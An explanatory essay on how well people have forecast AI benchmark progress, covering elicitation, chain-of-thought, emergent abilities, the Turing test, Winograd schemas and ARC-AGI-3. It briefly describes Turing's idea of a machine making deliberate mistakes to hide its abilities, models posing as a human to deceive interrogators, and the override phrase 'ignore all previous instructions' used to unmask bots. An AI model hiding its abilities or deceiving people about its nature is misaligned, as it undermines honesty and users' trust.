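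Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these might draw attention to what their models could do in a cyberattack. For SWE-bench Verified, they reasoned that companies train their models specifically to do well on it and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI thought this reasoning was sound and was puzzled that the score stopped at 81%. It doubted that faulty questions were the cause because it estimated that only 5–10% of the questions were faulty. If the true share is nearer 20%, faulty questions could explain the whole shortfall.

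People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but were no more accurate overall. Although the respondents were more confident about AI than almost anyone else, their largest error was to underestimate revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. The AI Futures Project, one of the groups behind the survey, gives the same summary in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

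### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025, it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute's report on the survey, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

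A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A model with an independent 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for a single model's score, but a more plausible one for the best score among many models, which is what the question measured. The experts' forecasts were too low, but 15 problems are too few to tell by how much.

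In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the institute asked for forecasts of a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates how long a software task can be for a model to complete it 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts predicted it would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

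These forecasts may yet prove only slightly too low. The longer forecast looks stranger, because the experts as a group seem to have expected the trend to slow sharply right after 2026. The median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in the rest of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, but going from there to eight hours in 2030 means doubling only every two and a half to three years. Superforecasters gave 2028 for the eight-hour mark, one of the few cases in which they expected faster progress than the experts.

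### Leaked questions and narrow training

Benchmark scores can rise because a model has seen the test questions, or because its developer trained it for that kind of question and little else. Either would make a benchmark a poor guide to general ability. The forecasters were still partly at fault, because they were predicting the scores themselves and could have allowed for narrow training, as the SWE-bench forecasters did.

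Steinhardt's rules banned training on the test questions, as *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* sets out, but some could still have slipped in. MMLU includes questions from existing practice papers, which people may have posted online, and OpenAI had already let test questions into GPT-3's training text by mistake. The rules also excluded models that used a calculator or ran code. A code-running version of GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH soon after the June 2023 deadline, but that score would not have counted even if it had come in time.

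The olympiad is a better test because it sets new problems every year, so models can't have memorised the answers. If leaks explained most of the progress, models should have done much worse there than on MATH. But they reached gold-medal level in 2025, the outcome both groups of forecasters had considered least likely.

Narrow training explains some of the surprise on MATH but much less of the surprise on MMLU. Both of the big MATH records came from models with extra training on mathematics, so those scores overstate what a general language model could do at the time. The warning by MATH's creators also looks partly right, since larger size alone didn't produce the gains. The 2023 record on MMLU came from GPT-4 with five worked examples in its prompt and no extra training for the test.

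Benchmarks can also get fresh questions by asking about the future. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores models on the probabilities they assign to events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in the training text, as Epoch AI explains. Its launch paper, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), found that the best models did about as well as the median member of the public. By October 2025, 21 entries on the leaderboard ranked above the public median, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of evidence by Metaculus. The best model then had a Brier score of 0.101, somewhat worse than the superforecasters' 0.081.

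In July 2026 the institute claimed that models had matched superforecasters. Earlier that year its own panel had predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. If the institute's claim holds up, all three groups' dates were probably too late again.

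The ForecastBench result may not hold up. Some of the questions come from betting markets, and models are given the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that no entrant had reliably beaten that price and 442 had done worse. A model could therefore rank highly on these questions by copying a price that people had worked out. The human baseline also dates from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says in *Not So Fast* that models haven't equalled superforecasters in its own work, though it admits the sample is small. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but Metaculus also found that its best human forecasters were ahead of the models as of May 2026. Nobody in this dispute denies that models have improved a great deal on questions they can't have memorised.

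### Why the 2016 survey looks better

Levermore calculated a respectable Brier score of 0.21 for the researchers surveyed in 2016. If we treat the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament as yes-or-no events, the experts score 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. The difference from 2016 doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters became much worse after GPT-3.

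Most of that difference comes from which outcomes each average included. All four tournament outcomes happened, so every low probability counted as an error. In 2016 the researchers also gave low probabilities to many tasks that AI hadn't managed by 2023, such as winning a robot race, which improved their score. If we score only the ten tasks that AI did manage, their Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.56, almost the same as the tournament experts' score. Both groups gave probabilities that were too low for the advances that happened.

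The forecasts also covered different subjects. In 2016, overestimates of progress in games and robotics offset underestimates in language and code, but nothing offset the underestimates on MATH and MMLU. Accuracy also varied by subject in Steinhardt's contest, where forecasters did well on video and slightly overestimated progress on altered images.

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a broader set of 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall tendency to expect progress that was too slow or too fast. When the forecasts were too optimistic, they were usually far too optimistic, with the true value below their 10th percentile. Forecasters underestimated how quickly language models would improve at exam questions and mathematics, rather than AI progress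 in general, and some of them repeated the error after seeing it once.

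## Why the early models did not show what later ones would do

The forecasters who expected 12.7% on MATH could look up earlier models' scores, so a lack of data doesn't fully explain their mistake. A model can score much lower than it could with better prompting, and even an accurate score can predict poorly how a model a hundred times larger will perform. People also cited results from outdated models and guessed wrongly how much companies would spend. A careful observer in early 2020, just before GPT-3, could have allowed for some of this.

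### What a failed prompt proves

When a language model answers badly, it may lack the ability, or the prompt may have failed to elicit it. Jiang and colleagues studied this in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), using fill-in-the-blank sentences. A model that gets "Obama is a _ by profession" wrong may still get "Obama worked as a _" right. They raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6% by searching automatically for better wordings and combining the answers to several of them. They concluded that any single prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows.

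Researchers use the word "elicitation" for the prompting, training or tools that bring out what a model can do. Early users of GPT-3 discovered how much it mattered. The blog post *GPT-3* (July 2020) warns that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". The same month, Gwern tweeted that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", quoted in the online discussion *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020). He added that when GPT-3 failed him, he nearly always found a prompt and settings that worked.

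This rule has limits, because people could use it to excuse any failure. Many failed prompts are better evidence that a model can't do a task than one is. GPT-3 failed WiC, the word-sense test, under every wording that Brown and colleagues tried, which was fairly good evidence that it couldn't do the task.

### Asking for the steps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known example of elicitation. In one of its problems, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when its prompt included a solved example that gave only the final answer. When the example also showed the reasoning, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

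The written steps help because a model's own output becomes part of its input. Once the model has written "23 − 20 = 3", it only has to add 6 to 3. If it answers directly, it has to do the whole calculation before it writes the first digit.

The researchers wrote eight worked examples that included the reasoning and tested several models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems. The sizes given for the GPT-3 versions are the researchers' best guess.

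| Model | Parameters | Correct when answering directly | Correct with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM (Google) | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The largest GPT-3's score tripled, but this was a 2022 version that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so the result doesn't prove that the GPT-3 of May 2020 could have done as well. PaLM gained even more, and its 56.9% beat the previous record of 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 specially trained for these problems.

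Wei and colleagues checked whether the reasoning itself helped. When they had another Google model, LaMDA, write a row of dots before its answer, it scored 6.4%, about the same as when it answered directly. It scored 6.1% when it wrote its reasoning after the answer and 14.3% when it wrote it before. The technique still depended on who wrote the examples. Two of the researchers couldn't write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that let the model do it perfectly. If the third hadn't tried, the other two might have reported that the model couldn't reverse a list.

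The instruction Davis tried, "Let's think step by step", can make a model write out its reasoning without worked examples, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports.

An observer in early 2020 could have read Jiang's paper and treated GPT-2's scores as minimum estimates of its ability. But the gains known by then were modest, such as the 8.5 points in that paper and the 10 points GPT-2 gained on LAMBADA from a simple filter. The effect of writing out steps was much harder to foresee. Researchers had trained models to do this since 2017, but GPT-2 had only 1.5 billion parameters, and in the 2022 experiment a model of about that size did worse when it wrote out steps. Anyone who had tried the idea on GPT-2 would probably have given up on it.

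### Training on instructions and ratings

A model trained only to predict text treats an instruction as text to continue, not as a request. If the input is "Write a thank-you note to my aunt", a plausible next line is "Write a thank-you note to my uncle", because the text might come from a list of exercises.

OpenAI changed this with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It first trained GPT-3 on good answers that people had written to sample requests. Then people ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Those predictions served as the reward in a final stage of training, by reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

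Raters preferred the full-size InstructGPT's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model surely didn't know more, but it did what people asked. Much of the difference the public noticed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was that users no longer needed to know prompting tricks such as giving worked examples.

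Paul Christiano and his colleagues published the basic method, training programs on human preferences, in 2017, well before GPT-3. Someone in early 2020 could therefore have expected developers to make language models more cooperative, but would have found it hard to guess that this could matter more to users than a hundredfold increase in size.

### Sudden jumps in scores

Better prompts can't explain every surprise. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Its examples included GPT-3's arithmetic and the MMLU benchmark, on which models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing.

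GPT-3's failure on WiC was easy to misread. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design or training method was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. The full-size PaLM later scored above chance without that change. It reads in one direction, as GPT-3 does, but was trained with about eight times as much computation.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and a single wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. Then:

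share of answers fully correct ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The middle column falls steadily, but the last column stays close to zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate this effect. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a 0.1% chance of getting each question right will score zero about nine times in ten, and so appear to have no ability.

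Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the scores improved smoothly with model size. Testing with many more questions showed that even the smallest version beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which they admit isn't true, but the real curves had roughly the predicted shape.

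Wei and colleagues had accepted part of this argument the year before. They had noticed that small models assigned increasing probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, since jumps also appeared on tasks with a single choice, where errors can't compound over many tokens. Multiple-choice scoring can still hide progress, because a model gets no credit for raising the right option from last place to second.

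Later experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two gradual measures on MMLU, including the probability given to the right option, and still found that performance rose sharply once a model's loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to add, changing only the random starting point, and tested them on longer numbers. Even under a gradual measure, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly.

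That second finding matters because companies rarely train a huge model more than once. In a hypothetical case where 10% of models of one size learn a skill and 90% of models ten times larger do, a company that trains one of each has an 81% chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed. That result would look like a sharp threshold even if the odds of learning the skill rose gradually with size.

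*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several gradual measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed suddenly at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the way models are scored explains some jumps but not all. It does not settle which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

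The jump in fully correct answers matters to people who use the models, whatever its cause, because an answer that is mostly right can still be useless, like a phone number with one wrong digit.

In early 2020, anyone with a copy of GPT-2 could have measured the probability it gave to each correct digit of a sum, and checked whether this rose across the four published sizes. A rise would have been a sign that larger models might add correctly. But they would have needed to choose addition in advance from thousands of possible skills. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that progress had been gradual by studying models that already existed, which is easier than predicting when GPT-3 would learn to add.

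### Citing old failures as current

The data people had were also often out of date. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) accused fellow language researchers of describing the best systems as much less capable than they were. His main example is a 2017 experiment in which two researchers altered passages in a reading test to fool programs but not people. The best system they studied dropped from 81 points to 39. A 2019 system dropped only from 89 to 69, yet widely cited papers from 2020 still used the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

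Careful studies of a model's weaknesses usually appear long after the model. Bowman picked ten such papers at random from a 2021 conference. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median gap between model and paper was nearly three years. The sample was small, and a second check at a later conference found a gap of two years, but even two years is long in this field. On one version of the Winograd test of pronouns, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while its successor DeBERTa got 96%.

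He also criticised how people use tests built entirely from questions that some model got wrong. That model will score zero on such a test even if it answers almost every other question correctly. ANLI is a test of this kind, and the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored at chance on it. Such tests can still help compare models, but a low score doesn't show that a model is bad at reasoning in general.

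Bowman accepted that good analysis takes time and that exaggerated claims of success do harm too. Some researchers may play down what models can do in the hope of discouraging harmful uses. He thought this would backfire, because a company that sees a system working well will stop listening to people who say it doesn't work, including when they warn that it is biased. Understating models' abilities also leaves everyone less prepared for better systems.

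In early 2020, readers could easily avoid this mistake by checking which model a paper had tested. Marcus didn't make it, because GPT-2 was still among the leading models when he tested it that January. Ernest Davis came closer to making it with his advice about GPT-3, but he did say where his evidence came from.

### Money and new methods

Someone who understood GPT-2 perfectly still couldn't have known from it how much companies would spend on its successors. Estimates at the time put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, a hundred times as much as GPT-2. In 2020, Gwern thought models with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million. He said many researchers thought it absurd to scale GPT-3 up another hundred times, though he estimated that GPT-3 had cost only about a ten-thousandth as much as the Manhattan Project.

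In *Humans are struggling to understand LLM Progress*, a short post on an economics blog, Joy suggests that people underestimated progress partly because they underestimated how much money would be spent on it. She compares AI with the Manhattan Project. The physicist Niels Bohr had said that building the bomb would mean turning the whole country into a factory, which he didn't expect anyone to do. After a briefing on the project, he told Edward Teller that the Americans had done exactly that.

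Someone in early 2020 could have seen that spending could grow a lot, because GPT-2 had cost less than one engineer's salary. It was much less clear, even to Gwern, whether investors would provide the money, since that depended on products that didn't exist. A cautious forecaster could have made separate predictions for different levels of spending, which would at least have shown how much the results depended on it.

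New training methods were harder to anticipate. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such a model practices on problems whose answers a computer can check, and gets a reward when its steps lead to the right answer. It can then use more computation on a hard question by writing more steps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how these models move from carrying out procedures to planning a strategy.

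By early 2020, programs had mastered board games through reinforcement learning, and some researchers had trained models to write out their steps. But nobody could have worked out from GPT-2's scores that combining the two methods would succeed, or when. At most, an observer could reasonably have raised the upper end of any forecast to allow for unknown improvements.

### Predicting abilities in 2025 and 2026

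Forecasters now have far more models to learn from. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used 38 models to test six formulas, fitting each formula to older models and checking its predictions for newer ones. The formula they chose for their own forecasts uses a future model's release date to estimate its overall rating on a website where people vote for the better of two answers. It then converts that rating into a benchmark score. In the tests, this formula's typical error was about 10 percentage points.

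They made one forecast for models with a simple set of tools and another for models with the best tools and prompts available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, solved about 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with their simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one. So the way people set up and prompted a model still mattered about as much in 2025 as it had for GPT-3.

We can compare their forecasts with the results at the end of 2025, and with the median forecasts in the AI Digest's survey:

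| Benchmark | Formula, for January 2026 | Survey, for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The formula did about as well as people on the first two. It did much worse on RE-Bench, where the researchers had data only for simple setups. They had also warned that their forecasts might be too low, because the formula left out the gains from letting models reason for longer, which they had no good way to measure.

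Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumed that:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 4 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score less than 0.1% and GPT-5 about 2%. The best models' capability has been rising by about 0.55 a year. If that continued, the next three yearly scores would be 8%, 32% and 71%. Anyone who watched only this benchmark would see scores near zero and then a sudden rise, even though capability had risen steadily.

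This helps explain why GPT-2 was such a poor guide to later models. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Putting many benchmarks on one scale reveals progress that a single hard test misses. The combined scale works less well for a new and very hard benchmark, because scores near zero give little information about its difficulty. In early 2020 there were too few models and shared tests to build such a scale.

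A single capability score also can't show which skills a model will gain. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability suggested, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. According to the 2025 survey of emergent abilities, it is still hard to predict a particular skill by extrapolating from smaller models. Overall progress seems easier to predict. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and converted the result into an estimated METR-style task length of 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30.

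## Deciding in advance what counts as intelligent

Even if forecasters predict a future model's score exactly, people may disagree about whether a model with that score is intelligent, as they did with GPT-3. They could try to prevent this by agreeing on a test before any machine can pass it. People have proposed such tests since 1950, and machines have now passed several without ending the argument.

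### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. He replaced it with a game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the usual modern version, a person and a machine both claim to be human.

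Typing hides the machine's appearance and lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks the player to add 34,957 and 70,764. The player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621 (the correct answer is 105,721). Turing doesn't mention the error there, but later in the paper he writes that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. To win, a machine may therefore have to hide some of its abilities.

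Turing accepted that a machine might lose the imitation game because it thinks very differently from a person, so losing proves little. He put more weight on winning, arguing that we can't feel other people's thoughts but politely assume they think, and that a machine that converses as well as they do has a claim to the same treatment.

Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. He also predicted that people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". People now call some language models "reasoning models", but others still dispute that machines think.

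### The Chinese room and the stored table

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argued that a machine could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program could use stored information about restaurants to infer that he didn't eat the hamburger.

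Searle imagines himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People pass in more Chinese symbols. He looks up their shapes in the rulebook and passes back the symbols it prescribes. He doesn't know it, but the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the rulebook as a program would do, and he still understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

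One reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This isn't conclusive, because something could go on in his head that he isn't aware of, just as he recognises a face without knowing how. Searle says that people who make this reply assume what they need to prove, but his certainty that nothing in the room understands Chinese is also only an intuition, about a case nobody has encountered.

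Unlike the octopus argument, Searle's argument is compatible with a machine giving perfect answers forever. So someone who said in 2020 that GPT-3 understood nothing in Searle's sense hadn't underestimated what it or any later model could do, because they had made no prediction about that.

The philosopher Ned Block made a narrower objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), arguing that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one was intelligent. His example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts that way and prints the next line. It would pass a Turing test of that length, but the only intelligence involved would be that of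 the people who wrote the conversations.

Nobody could build this machine. Even for a ten-turn conversation with 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, the table would need 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ entries, while GPT-3 has about 10¹¹ parameters. At least one doubter in 2019 nevertheless compared GPT-2 to a compressed table of this kind. But a program too small to store all the answers has to work some of them out, as GPT-3 did with sums that weren't in its training text. This doesn't make GPT-3 intelligent, but it does show that evidence about how a model gets its answers could satisfy Block, whereas Searle's argument rules out every program.

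Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but thinks its use of language is enough to show this. He compares it to a man who courts someone with poetry that a friend whispers to him. On this view, we can keep judging intelligence by behaviour, as long as we notice when the words are someone else's.

### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI, said that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, many critics objected that it wasn't thinking. The tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it is now called the AI effect.

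Turing had noticed something similar in 1950. People told him that a machine would never do some particular thing, such as learn from experience or have a sense of humour. If he described a method for doing it, they weren't impressed, because the method had to be mechanical and so seemed to them "really rather base". He also thought that people like to believe they are superior to the rest of creation.

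Some of the critics may have learned something, even though the AI effect sounds like prejudice. Before there were good chess programs, it was reasonable to think that playing chess well required broad intelligence, since the people who played well seemed to have it. Then a program that could do nothing except play chess beat the world champion. After that, it was sensible to treat skill at chess as a weaker sign of intelligence. But prejudiced people also say "that isn't really thinking", so the remark alone isn't enough to tell the two groups apart.

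### A pronoun test for common sense

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he hoped would be harder to cheat than Turing's. He based it on a sentence from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis:

> The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.

Here "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers seem to need some knowledge of what councils and demonstrators want. A pair of sentences like this is a Winograd schema.

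*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules of the test. Word associations alone mustn't give away the answer, so the rules exclude a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going fast. The test uses only one sentence from each pair, picked at random. Any method that ignores the word that differs between the two, such as always choosing the nearest noun, will be right half the time. People get about 95% right.

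Ernest Davis wrote most of the original schemas, at about three an hour. He and Gary Marcus both co-authored the paper, so two well-known sceptics about language models also supported this test.

| Date | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | best of six entries in a contest, on 60 similar questions | 58% |
| 2018 | first system to beat chance on the original schemas | 57.1% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
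| May 2019 | a language model with extra training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a language model, with extra training | 90.1% |

The 2018 figure comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), which concludes that a program could exploit the test, like Turing's, without having human-level intelligence. By OpenAI's figures, people score 92% or more, which put GPT-2 about 21 points behind them. Nine months later, that gap had almost closed.

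Supporters of the test had expected that a system able to pass it would have a reasonable amount of common sense and be able to act intelligently in general. Kocijan and colleagues now consider both claims false. They had assumed that machines, like people, would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, but language models seemed to manage it with patterns learned from huge amounts of text. The schemas also covered only a small part of common sense, with hardly anything about crafts such as knitting or about what one person thinks another believes. The designers never asked systems to explain their answers, because they had no clear way to mark the explanations.

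Some schemas also broke the rules. Other researchers found that word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard version. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. A system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, roughly what the first successful system got. But these sentences can't explain RoBERTa's 90.1%. Even if it solved all 37 by word association, it must have answered about 89% of the others correctly.

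Extra training on very similar questions is a more plausible explanation. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments in which scores fell significantly after researchers removed several unfair advantages. But those experiments covered only models with extra training for the task, and GPT-2 had none. Its score of 70.7% in February 2019 was arguably better evidence of general progress than the higher scores that followed, although it was much further from human performance.

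### The Turing test in 2025

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The study covered 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages. The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the human.

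| Machine | Told to play a character? | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | no | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A result near 50% could mean that a machine is convincing or that the interrogators are guessing. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, to tell these apart. Interrogators spotted it more than three times out of four, so they weren't just guessing. When GPT-4.5 played a character, interrogators picked it as the human over the real person more than half the time.

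The character was a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang, mostly wrote fewer than five words at a time and knew little about the world. Telling GPT-4.5 to play this character doubled its success rate. Jones and Bergen reject the objection that the people who wrote the prompt deserve the credit, because developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt.

Turing's own forecast set a lower bar. He predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, so a machine has to fool them at least 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 and Llama did so overall even without a character to play, although they fell just short with the undergraduates. On this evidence, his forecast was about 25 years too early.

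Jones and Bergen think the Turing test measures how human a machine seems, and that this is no longer the same as how intelligent it is. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen suggest that people no longer see the traditional signs of intelligence as distinctively human, which looks like the AI effect. A simpler explanation is that everyone knows computers can do arithmetic, so a sum is a bad way to identify one, even for an interrogator who thinks arithmetic takes intelligence. The most effective strategies were saying something strange and telling the other player to ignore all previous instructions. Some people judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

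The test also depends on how carefully people read. Sarah Constantin made this point in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), soon after GPT-2 came out. OpenAI's hand-picked samples all looked normal when she skimmed them, but when she concentrated, she noticed that some unicorns had one horn and then four, that day turned to dusk just as the morning mist cleared, and that a human brain measured one and a half cubic centimetres. A few of her acquaintances couldn't find anything wrong even when they tried. She concluded that GPT-2 could already pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot".

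She doubted that conversation reveals much about reasoning even among people. She had interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, but most couldn't solve a simple mathematical problem. Several commenters replied that they could easily tell how clever someone was from a chat, and she acknowledged that they might ask more probing questions than she did. One commenter also found GPT-2's text far less coherent than anything he usually read online.

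If Constantin was right, someone who skimmed a GPT-2 sample in 2019 would have thought too highly of the model, while someone who read the same sample carefully would have judged it correctly but might have assumed that language models would always make such mistakes. Constantin wrote only that explicit reasoning was generally beyond machine learning's "current capabilities", which was a fair description at the time.

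### ARC-AGI-3

A third kind of test does not involve conversation. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs benchmarks, defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them.

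Two leading models from earlier in 2026 scored only 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The other set-up used features OpenAI had designed for long tasks, which kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed the conversation when it grew long. The choice of set-up affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's set-up, well above its best result in the standard one. OpenAI had made a similar point about an earlier model in July, in *How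 enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard set-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage made the same comparison. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, and the improvement is still very large.

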